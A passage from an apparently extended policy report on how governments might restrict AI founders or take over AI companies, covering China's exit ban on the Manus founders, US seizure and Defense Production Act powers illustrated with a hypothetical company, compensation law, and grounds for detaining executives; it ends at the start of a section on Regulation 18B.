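The conditions for release are the best guide to why a state is detaining someone. If it would free an owner who signed over his shares, it is holding him to get the shares. Milch's officials offered Junkers that bargain, so the treason charge was a pretext. Nobody asked Qian for property, and keeping him in California was at least consistent with the fear that he would build missiles for China, although the deportation order undermined that rationale.

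Other useful evidence includes who profits and whether officials treat similar people alike. According to Byers, the prosecutor who threatened Junkers received three million marks' worth of the company's shares soon afterwards. Other Russian tycoons had used tax schemes like those of Yukos, but those who stayed out of politics mostly kept their companies. Independent review, where it exists, is also a guide. The case against Junkers collapsed as soon as a court examined it, and the documents in Qian's luggage proved harmless.

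These signs can conflict. The charges against Viacheslav Bohuslaiev of Motor Sich concern specific engine sales to Russia, which suggests a real security reason, but his long detention without a verdict makes them harder to rely on. A government can also have both kinds of motive at once. The German air force did want Junkers's aircraft, but this was not evidence that he was a traitor.

### Dictatorship, occupation and war

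If the ten men at Farm Hall count as one case, six of the seven cases in the table occurred under a dictatorship, during an occupation or during a war. Dictatorships detained Junkers, Tupolev and Korolev. The Allies captured the Farm Hall scientists in a defeated and occupied Germany. France was still at war when it arrested Renault, and the United States arrested Qian during the Korean War. Khodorkovsky is the exception, because Russia in 2003 still held contested elections, though Putin was already tightening his control.

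Of these cases, the last two years of Qian's confinement, from the Korean armistice in July 1953 to August 1955, come closest to detention by a democracy at peace. Qian was a foreign citizen, and the law let the president restrict foreigners' departure without proving a crime. An American founder of an AI company would be in a stronger position.

These cases were chosen because they resemble what a government might do to the people who run an AI company, so they do not show how often states detain inventors. The list leaves out people detained without trial under Britain's wartime Regulation 18B, few of whom had invented anything. More importantly, it leaves out inventors whom governments decided not to detain. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, was working on the American bomb project in 1942. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, wanted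 to intern him as an enemy alien for the rest of the war, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson refused to sign the internment letter, and Szilard went on working.

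## How has China restricted AI founders and their companies?

In 2026 China made the American company Meta give up Manus, an AI business it had bought from Chinese founders, but China has not nationalized a leading AI company. Newspapers reported that officials kept two of Manus's founders in the country for months, and that top AI staff at private Chinese companies now need permission to go abroad. Officials seem to have worried mainly about losing technology and people to the United States.

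### The sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The company started in Beijing in 2022, released the agent in March 2025 and moved its headquarters to Singapore that July. Gordon suggests in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that it may have moved because of American rules, which largely bar US investment in Chinese AI and restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

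On December 29, 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion, and would close Manus's remaining operations in China. In January, China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with laws on export control, technology trade and overseas investment.

Only unnamed sources have described what happened next. Three people told the Financial Times that in March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. Nobody had charged them, and The Manila Times' *China bars Manus co-founders from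 leaving country* (2026) reported that they could still travel inside the country. The Wall Street Journal also reported the restriction, according to The Wire China. But foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said on March 26 that he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

On April 27 the NDRC announced that the office for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited the sale and told the parties to undo it. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, collects the official statements on the case, but none of them mentions a travel ban.

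Meta and Manus had already begun to merge. Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team, and earlier investors had received their money. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, as Stan reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). On August 11 Manus announced that it would soon be independent again and would delete some of the data that users had generated since the sale, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Manus formally resumed independent operations on September 1, with its founders still in charge.

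Manus did not say then who owned its shares or how it and Meta had divided the intellectual property, 晓静 (2026) noted in *Manus正式恢复独立运营，原创始团队继续领导公司*, published on the news site of Tencent, one of the investors. A person close to the deal later told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that Tencent, Sequoia China and others had raised money to buy the shares back from Meta, that Meta had recovered what it paid, and that Chinese capital now dominates the ownership (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*). In October Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit*.

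The founders can apparently travel again. In August the Financial Times, again citing unnamed sources, reported that China planned to lift the ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore, according to Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. Both men appeared at a product launch there in September, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. Their appearance is better evidence than an anonymous briefing because people at the event could see them. Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reports that Xiao was still chief executive in early December and that the company was still in Singapore.

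The ban therefore seems to have lasted five to seven months and ended around the time Manus left Meta. Regulators had reportedly told the company that its operations would be unaffected once the separation was complete. The investigation might have closed then simply because there was no longer a sale to investigate. But if the founders' release depended on undoing the sale, the ban was also a way to force its reversal.

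### How exit bans work

China's exit and entry law, in force since 2013, lets government departments stop citizens who might endanger national security or interests from leaving the country, even without a criminal charge. Courts can also bar people involved in unsettled civil cases from leaving. Gordon writes that Beijing routinely imposes exit bans on people it may want to investigate, including some foreigners. Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad* reports that the US government has warned travelers that China can impose a ban without a fair and transparent process.

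Since officials did not acknowledge the ban on Xiao and Ji, its legal basis is unclear. A new regulation, which took effect on September 15, 2026, after the case was largely over, explicitly lets officials stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology import or export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Citizens who return after committing illegal acts abroad that harm national security can face an exit ban of six months to three years, according to CNA's *China's new tech, national security exit-entry rules take effect*.

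Officials must normally give written notice of an exit ban and state the legal grounds, according to Chiang Rai Times' *China Unveils Sweeping Border Rules That Spark Global Debate*. But they can withhold the notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so some people may learn of a ban only at the airport. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned that officials define national security so broadly that people could easily lose even these protections, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026). China's immigration authority says the new exit-entry regulation will not restrict normal travel, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026).

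As written, this technology clause applies to an engineer only if she breaks a rule, but the number of rules she could break is growing. Since June 2026 China has been able to review companies that send technical experts abroad or run training there, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). In October the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list, including some models with more than 2 trillion parameters, or weights. Its reasons included preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, according to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026). Of all these measures, this proposal comes closest to treating the technology itself as dangerous. If it takes effect, a founder who moves her engineers to Singapore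 might break an export rule without selling anything.

### Leverage over a company registered abroad

Manus's parent company was in Singapore and its owner, Meta, was in California, so Chinese officials could not simply transfer the shares. But they could reach two of Manus's three founders, and the group still had legal entities in Beijing and Wuhan, according to FrenchWeb's *La Chine interdit de sortie de territoire les fondateurs de MANUS*. If Meta had ignored the order, it would have owned a company whose chief executive and chief scientist could not leave China.

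It is hard to say how much the ban contributed, because China had other ways to pressure everyone involved. Tencent is a Chinese company, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, so either might have cooperated without the ban.

The method also works less well on founders who live abroad. Xiao and Ji lived in Singapore, and officials could hold them only because they were in China for the meeting. The next founder who gets such an invitation may stay away, though that would be harder if her husband and children were in China and could not leave.

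### Permission to travel

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies, some of whom must hand in their passports. In 2025 officials reportedly advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, without forbidding it. By May 2026 they had begun requiring some AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people by their importance to the country, so a junior researcher may need permission when her manager does not.

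In September, China extended the same requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Neither article establishes how many people the restrictions cover, and the industry ministry did not respond to questions about them.

Requiring approval to travel abroad is milder than an exit ban, because permission may be granted. But researchers can be put on the approval list because they are good at their jobs, whereas an exit ban normally follows some suspicion about a person's conduct.

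### American investment

In April 2026 the NDRC and other Chinese regulators also told several technology companies, including the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun, to refuse US money in funding rounds unless the government approved it. They set similar limits on sales of existing shares in ByteDance, TikTok's owner. This account too comes from unnamed sources, and the Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the matter, according to AsiaOne's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports*.

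The United States also restricts the same investments, and in October it widened its limits on AI and chip deals in China (Stan, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, 2026). When a Chinese AI company loses an American investor, either government's restrictions may therefore be the cause.

### Jack Ma and Bao Fan

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized Chinese financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Ten days later the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, which was about to raise more than $34 billion. Ma stayed out of public view for almost three months, but nobody has shown that officials detained him. Regulators then made Ant reorganize. Under this pressure, Ma gave up control of the company in 2023, although the state had not bought it or charged him with a crime.

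Bao Fan was treated much more harshly. He ran China Renaissance, an investment bank that had arranged many of the country's technology mergers. In February 2023 the bank said it could not reach him, and it later said he was cooperating with an investigation. He resigned a year later, and news outlets reported his release only in August 2025. The authorities never publicly explained what he was supposed to have done. Reports linked his disappearance to a corruption inquiry involving a former colleague, so the case probably had little to do with technology, but it shows how long officials can hold a well-known businessman without a public charge.

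Xiao and Ji fared better than either man. Beijing had objected to Ant's business itself, but Stefanie Kam, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao that in Manus's case it objected only to the American buyer. The founders could therefore satisfy the government by changing owners.

### Steering instead of seizing

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing rarely needs to seize AI companies because it can already steer them. Officials register models before release, review how companies handle data, and influence who gets state contracts and computing power. A takeover would add little control, and it might slow the company down and drive away its best researchers, whom the state needs to be both motivated and obedient.

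The essay does expect harsher measures under some conditions. These include a Taiwan crisis, a serious misuse incident and defiance by an indispensable company. Beijing might also act more harshly if American developers crossed a dangerous threshold of capability while China relied on private companies whose interests differed from the state's, or if leading Chinese companies came to depend on foreign data centers or foreign ownership structures that it found unacceptable. Even then, the essay expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access and a larger role for the Communist Party inside companies before any expropriation.

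The Manus case fits this prediction fairly well. The government objected to foreign ownership, got it reversed and left the founders in charge. If Meta did recover its money, the result was close to a forced sale at cost. But the case is a weak test of the prediction. Manus has no large model of its own, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Chinese investors were willing to buy it. A better test would be a company like DeepSeek refusing a direct order, but no such refusal has become public.

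### Whether talent and capital leave

Pressure on founders may drive away the people and money that China wants to keep. Gordon says that founders who stay in China lose access to American funding and chips, while those who move abroad attract Beijing's attention when they try to sell their companies. Some may respond by starting their companies overseas. Travel limits could also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* quotes Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, who said that China had been good at attracting them back but that "these might be one way journeys". Restrictions can also give an expert a reason to leave, as they probably did with Qian Xuesen.

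These predictions are plausible, but the articles making them give no figures for people who have left or stayed away. The best evidence comes from the earlier crackdown. Gordon blames the actions against Ant and the ride-hailing company Didi for a years-long chill in Chinese technology, though pandemic lockdowns and a property slump also hurt investment in that period.

Manus has had no trouble attracting money or applicants so far. Its October funding round reportedly valued it at $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid, and Xiao said it received more than a thousand résumés within a day of the September launch. It is also moving back toward China. All 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing, and it is building a team to make products for the Chinese market, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*.

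Lee cautions against comparing a paper valuation with Meta's cash offer, and the business had grown in the meantime. The applicants were willing to work for a company that had just reconciled with the government, so their applications are weak evidence about founders who now plan to register elsewhere. Lee expects Chinese technology companies to rely more on Chinese investors and stock markets, and thinks Beijing may have sped up that change. Officials who wanted American investors out may not see their departure as a loss.

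## What could a US president lawfully take from an AI company?

A US president could order an AI company to put military work first and, if it refused, could probably take over its data centres temporarily. No current law clearly lets him take an American owner's shares or keep the company's model weights, and Congress did not write any of the seizure laws to shut companies down. He would have to pay for what he took, but the courts might take years to settle the amount.

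### The steel seizure

The main limit on the president comes from a labor dispute. During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union threatened to strike for higher wages. A federal wage board proposed a raise, but the steel companies refused to pay it unless the government allowed larger price increases than it wanted to. President Truman believed that even a short strike would harm defense production. On April 8, 1952, he ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The managers kept running the mills under federal direction.

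Truman had other options. The Taft-Hartley Act, a labor law that Congress had passed over his veto in 1947, let him ask a court to postpone the strike. He disliked the act and blamed the companies more than the union. Another law let him place compulsory orders for steel and seize the plants of companies that refused, but his officials thought this would take too long. He relied instead on his constitutional powers.

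The companies' lawyers were at a judge's home within half an hour of Truman's broadcast announcing the seizure. The case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, reached the Supreme Court in about a month. On June 2 the Court ruled against Truman, six to three. He returned the mills immediately, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's seizure of the steel mills. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it.

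Lawyers now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. He divided presidential acts into three categories.

1. If Congress has authorized the act, the president's power is at its greatest. A president who seized Vantry under a law passed for that purpose would be very hard to stop, provided he paid.

2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The result then depends heavily on circumstances.

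3. If the act goes against what Congress wants, openly or by implication, the president's power is at its lowest. He can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to him and that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had provided other ways to handle such disputes. As attorney general in 1941, he had supported Roosevelt's seizure of North American Aviation, but he explained why the facts of that case were different.

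The decision restricts a president less than its reputation suggests. Only Black and Justice William O. Douglas flatly rejected an emergency power to seize property without a statute. Justice Tom Clark thought a president could act alone in a grave enough emergency, unless Congress had provided a procedure he could use. The three dissenters would have let Truman keep the mills. A president who feared a catastrophe far worse than a steel shortage could therefore argue that he had the power to seize a company without a statute, but he would first have to explain why existing laws were not enough.

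### Seizure after a refused order

The law that Truman's officials considered too slow is still in force as section 3816 of Title 50 of the US Code, *Utilization of industry*. It requires neither a war nor a declared emergency. It lets the president place compulsory orders for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces. The orders can go to anyone whose plant, mine or other facility can produce the goods, or could readily be converted to do so.

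The company must put the order ahead of its other work and fill it on time. If it does not, the president may take immediate possession of the facility and have a federal agency run it. An officer of the company who willfully disobeys commits a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both.

Section 4882 of Title 10 gives the president a similar power in time of war or when war is imminent. According to FindLaw's *Industrial mobilization* (2024), he can order necessary products from any company that makes them or could make them. If the company refuses, he can seize a plant that makes arms, ammunition or other necessary supplies for the armed forces, or one that the government could readily convert to making them. The head of the department placing the order decides what price is reasonable.

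Section 4882 also carries up to three years in prison, but it omits the word "willfully", so an executive who sincerely believed an order was invalid might have less of a defense under it. The section does not define "imminent", and judges would probably hesitate to overrule a president who claimed that war over Taiwan was imminent.

Both laws allow the government to requisition a plant and pay the owner rent, but only after the company refuses or fails to fill an order. A company that fills the order keeps its plant, so an AI developer has a strong reason to comply under protest and challenge the order in court.

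### What remains of the Defense Production Act

*A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, points out that the Defense Production Act (DPA) contains many separate powers, some of them narrow. People often think of it as a law for nationalizing industry, which was more accurate in 1950, when Title II let the president requisition property. Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with the act's powers over prices, wages, labor disputes and consumer credit, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who cited today's DPA as authority to seize a company would be claiming a power that Congress chose not to renew, which would probably put him in the weakest category of Jackson's scheme.

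The act now has three titles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I covers compulsory orders, Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers.

Title I of the Defense Production Act is the part that could force an AI company to act. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analyzed it in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), after the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the act against Anthropic. Rozenshtein explains that the best-established power is to put government orders first, so the government gets the same product as other customers but does not have to wait for it. Officials use this power regularly, including for software.

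Title I also lets the president require companies to accept contracts, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defense. The government used the allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War but has hardly used it since, so courts have had little chance to decide how far it goes.

Rozenshtein thinks much depends on whether the government is demanding an existing product or a new one. If the Pentagon wanted Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits on military use, the government could argue that the model is the same and only the terms of sale differ. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. By default, federal rules let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, though the Commerce Department can direct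 otherwise. Rozenshtein considers the question close but thinks the broad wording of the allocation power may favor the government.

Forcing the company to retrain the model would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could argue that retraining counts as "development" of critical technology, which the act covers as a service. But under the major questions doctrine, courts are skeptical when officials claim vast powers from an ambiguous law. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment, if a company's choices about how its model behaves count as speech.

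Rozenshtein compares such an order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which does authorize compulsion, but judges might still be reluctant to make a company build something that conflicts with its product.

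### The December deadline

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiration date to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A temporary spending law then extended the act to December 11, according to the Congressional Record (2026). President Trump signed that law on September 2, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

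So the DPA was still in force in early December 2026, but close to lapsing. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that, as of November 30, Congress had not passed another spending law and senators expected a stopgap lasting until February or March. A stopgap would not renew the DPA automatically, because the September law renewed it in a separate clause.

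The DPA also lapsed in the fall of 2025. A few of its provisions never expire, but the priority and allocation powers do. During the lapse, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, but they could arguably still place orders under old ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Sections 3816 and 4882 belong to other laws, so they would survive a lapse.

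A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the DPA until September 2031. The bill would let the president use Title I powers only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. That limit may restrain presidents less than it seems to, since they can declare national emergencies themselves.

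### An order for model weights

Suppose the president uses section 3816 to order Vantry to deliver a copy of its latest model weights to the Army, and the company's founder and chief executive, Mara Holt, refuses. The government would have to meet several requirements before it could take anything.

The government would first have to show that the weights are "articles or materials" under section 3816, which Congress wrote in 1948 with physical goods in mind. The DPA defines materials to include some technical information, but section 3816 has no such definition, so Holt could argue that Congress left information out. She could also cite *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission*, in which a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that "articles" in a trade law meant physical things and not data sent electronically. The government might get around this by ordering the weights on hard drives,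 though a judge might see that as a trick.

The order would also have to be exclusively for the armed forces or the old Atomic Energy Commission, whose functions have since passed to other agencies. Congress authorizes the armed forces to buy software, and officials would not find it hard to describe a language model as military software. But an order would probably fail if its real purpose was to let civilian scientists test the model for dangers, or to keep Vantry from using it.

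The price of a leading model's weights would delay an order for them. If an order requires payments of more than $25 million, the president has to notify the Armed Services committees of both houses and then wait through 60 days of continuous session, which could take several months because breaks of more than three days do not count. Any realistic price for a copy of the weights would be far above $25 million. The president might try to avoid the limit by ordering a few months' access to the model for $24 million, but that order would not include the weights.

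Section 3816 also lets either house block the order during the wait. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by itself, so this power is probably void. The duty to notify Congress and wait would probably survive.

If the order met these tests and Holt still refused, the president could take possession of "any plant, mine, or other facility" belonging to Vantry. A data centre that makes trained models could reasonably count as a facility, but Vantry may rent its computers from a cloud company that has not refused any order. The section does not cover shares or board seats, or oblige engineers to work for the government. Soldiers might seize the building and find the weights encrypted, with the keys held by employees who had resigned.

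Vantry would be entitled to rent for the building and to fair compensation for anything it supplied. Rent makes sense for a factory that the owner will get back, but if the Army copied the weights while it held the data centre, Vantry would get the building back without regaining exclusive control of them. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so Vantry could claim that the government had permanently taken its most valuable secret.

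The president's strongest case is therefore for temporarily using a Vantry-owned data centre to run an existing model for the armed forces. His claim to keep the weights is much weaker. Truman's officials could give the steel mills back after losing in court. A judge could order officials to delete copied weights, but Vantry would have trouble proving that they had deleted every copy.

If war was imminent, the president could use section 4882 without notifying Congress, but that section applies to "products or materials", so Holt could make much the same argument about the weights.

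Federal law lets the government use a patented invention or a copyrighted work without permission, and the owner can sue only for compensation. This would not help officials much, because AI companies protect their weights mainly by keeping them secret, and officials with a right to use the weights would still need a way to get them.

### Powers over foreign property and communications

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which could let the president block a transfer of weights abroad, gives him little power to take property. He can confiscate property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and then only from foreigners who took part or helped. In a declared war, the Trading with the Enemy Act, which the government used against General Aniline, would let him take more. Neither law would let him take shares that truly belonged to Holt,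 an American.

The Supreme Court also rejected a broad reading of IEEPA when it struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs, shortly before Rozenshtein wrote his analysis.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities or take control of them. He can do this to radio stations in many kinds of proclaimed emergency, but to wire networks only during a war or threat of war. The government must pay just compensation for using or controlling a facility. An owner who rejects the president's offer receives 75% of it and can sue for more, as under several First World War laws.

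A president could try to use section 706 to disconnect a data centre from the internet, because the act defines wire communication broadly enough to include equipment that supports it. Using the section to take over the AI company that rents the data centre would be much harder to justify. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 review of laws that might support safety oversight, rates the DPA and IEEPA as particularly promising and the radio part of section 706 as less promising. Oversight is a more modest aim than a takeover, so these ratings are little help in judging whether any of the laws would justify a takeover.

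### A takeover to stop development

These laws would be a poor fit for a president who wanted to stop Vantry from creating an uncontrollable model.

| Law | When it applies | What it lets the president do | Could it stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3816 | Any time, for military orders | Take a facility after a refused order | Probably not; the government must run it for production |
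| Section 4882 | War or imminent war | Take a plant after a refused order | Probably not; it is for making military supplies |
| DPA, Title I | When national defense requires it, until December 11, 2026 | Put orders first, compel contracts, allocate resources | Possibly, by allocating the computers to other work |
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Block transactions with a foreign interest | Only by cutting off foreign money, customers or suppliers |
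| Section 706 | War or threat of war, for wire networks | Close or control communications facilities | It might disconnect a data centre, but training could perhaps continue inside |

If officials seized Vantry's data centre under section 3816 and switched it off, Holt could argue that they were doing the opposite of what Congress had authorized. The president might instead order so much military work that no computers were left for training. Courts might let that order stand for a while, but a judge who saw that the military had no use for the work would probably question the order's real purpose.

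The DPA's allocation power offers a better argument because the government once shut down an industry under a wartime allocation power with very similar wording. In October 1942 the War Production Board, which managed American industry during the war, ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would move to metals the war effort needed. The mine owners sued for compensation, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* that the government owed them nothing, since it had not occupied or used the mines.

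A president could similarly order that Vantry's chips go to military work and not to training a new model. But the board did not think gold was dangerous, and it was acting in the middle of a world war. A president using the DPA also has to find that a material is scarce and essential to defense before controlling its general distribution on the civilian market. That is easier to show for chips than for a model that he wants nobody to build. Still, if courts followed the gold mine case, the government might owe Vantry more for temporarily using its data centre than for closing it.

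Without a suitable statute, the president would have to rely on the Constitution, where his position might be stronger than Truman's. Congress has set procedures for getting output from unwilling companies but has enacted nothing comparable for halting a dangerous AI model, so an order to halt one might fall into Jackson's zone of twilight. The president's position could weaken if Congress voted down the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, because a later shutdown order would face the objection that defeated Truman, that Congress had considered the power and withheld it. If Congress passed the act, he would have statutory authority to order a shutdown.

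### Just compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires payment even when the government holds a business only briefly. In 1943 the government took over the Pewee Coal Company's mine to prevent a strike, and kept it for just over five months. It had the managers run the mine for the United States and fly the American flag there. The company later sued for its losses, and the government argued that it had never taken the mine, because the managers had stayed in charge.

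In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Supreme Court disagreed and upheld an award of $2,241.26 for the company's losses from wage changes the government had imposed. The ruling matters because in most American seizures the company's own staff have kept running it under federal orders. An AI company seized this way could still claim compensation. The justices did not agree on how far the government must cover a seized company's other losses, and four of them would have awarded Pewee nothing.

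A company may also lose customers while the government holds its property. The Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for more than three years during the Second World War, and the laundry had no other plant to serve its customers from. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that the owner could claim for the lost business as well as for the use of the building. Suppose Vantry's data centre would rent for $2 billion a year and the Army holds it for six months. The rent would be $1 billion. If customers worth another $3 billion left for a rival in that time, Vantry could claim part of that too.

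A permanent taking would raise much larger questions of value. The usual measure is the market price on the day of the taking, which Porcaro assumes in his example of a company with traded shares. At Anthropic's target valuation of $1.4 trillion, an error of 1% would be $14 billion, and in a crisis the price could easily be wrong by far more. Rumors of a seizure would drive it down. The government's urgent need for the technology might drive it up, but in *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a tugboat taken during the war, the Court held that the government did not have to pay for an increase in value caused by its own demand.

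A dangerous product would be harder still to value. If Vantry's latest model was too dangerous to sell, the government would argue that nobody would have paid much for it. Vantry would reply that it could have made the model safe within a year. A judge would have to estimate the chance that Vantry could have fixed a problem its engineers might not understand.

The amount of compensation owed would not necessarily stop a president from acting, because courts usually decide it afterwards. But a president cannot count on compensation to make an unauthorized seizure lawful. In the steel case, the Court upheld an order to return the mills rather than telling the government to pay for them and keep them.

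Most of these difficulties disappear if the owner agrees to sell. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman's seizure with the Trump administration's purchase of shares in Intel. Intel accepted the deal, and the government paid with money Congress had approved to encourage chipmaking. Buying control of a leading AI company would take far more money. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for the Defense Production Act for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even if Congress let the department spend the full amount on shares, that would buy about 2% of Anthropic at the target valuation.

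### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

British ministers have broader emergency powers than any of these American laws give a president. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The threat can be domestic, and the government does not have to wait for a company to refuse an order. The regulations can allow officials to requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation, so ministers could in principle seize or destroy a dangerous model. The regulations must be urgent, necessary and proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones. They cannot create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison, and courts can review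 them under human rights law, which normally requires compensation for property the state takes. Ministers did not use these powers during the Covid-19 pandemic, or to take over British Steel in 2025, when they asked Parliament for a new law.

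## Could a democracy lawfully detain an AI executive?

A democracy could lawfully arrest an AI executive who had broken an existing law. But building a dangerous model is not in itself a federal crime in the United States, and no American law clearly lets the government confine a citizen for what her next model might do. Britain had a law allowing preventive detention during the Second World War. Ministers issued 1,847 detention orders under it, and the courts freed one man, whom the police arrested again ten days later.

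### Treason and seditious conspiracy

Some people who expect AI to become more powerful than governments have asked whether building it is already treason. If Mara Holt says Vantry's next model could overpower any state and builds it anyway, she might seem to be preparing to overthrow the government.

The Constitution defines treason too narrowly for that. It consists only of levying war against the United States or adhering to its enemies, giving them aid and comfort. A conviction requires two witnesses to the same overt act or a confession in open court. According to Justia's *Treason*, the framers knew English kings had stretched the crime and wanted to stop Congress from widening it. Justia's *Levying War* adds that Chief Justice John Marshall, in a case about two associates of Aaron Burr, limited levying war to actually waging it. Holt is not waging war by training a model. If she gave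 the weights to a foreign government, that would be treason only if she meant to help the country and it was an enemy, which normally means one in open hostilities with the United States.

The seditious conspiracy statute, reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Seditious conspiracy* (2021), applies to two or more people who conspire to overthrow the government or resist its authority by force, even if they never carry out the plan. It carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors would need to prove an agreement to use force, and a founder who merely foresees that her product could weaken the government has made no such agreement. Her public predictions would not make up for the missing agreement, because the First Amendment protects even talk of lawbreaking unless the speaker intends to cause it imminently and is likely to succeed.

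The answer would change if Holt and her colleagues planned to use a model to seize power. That would be a conspiracy in the ordinary sense, although courts have not settled whether a purely digital attack counts as force.

### Offenses that could fit

Other crimes are easier to prove. An executive can go to prison for refusing a compulsory defense order, and can get up to 20 years for willfully exporting controlled technology without a license. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can count as an export, so Holt could commit this offense without sending anything abroad. The nuclear secrecy rules might also apply if a model could produce a working bomb design. Prosecutors would have to show that she passed the information on and at least had reason to believe that someone would use it against the United States.

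A judge could also jail Holt for contempt if she disobeyed a court order, such as one to shut down a model or hand over the keys to encrypted weights. This kind of confinement needs no criminal conviction, because its purpose is to make her comply. In 2015 a federal judge jailed Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant, for refusing to decrypt his hard drives. He spent more than four years in custody before an appeals court ruled that the law limited such confinement to 18 months.

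An arrest for a crime can also be preventive. Federal judges may hold some defendants before trial because they are dangerous, and the Supreme Court upheld this in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). But the law reserves this kind of detention mainly for violent crimes, serious drug crimes and other listed offenses. In an export case, prosecutors would normally first have to show that Holt might flee or obstruct justice.

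### Regulation 18B

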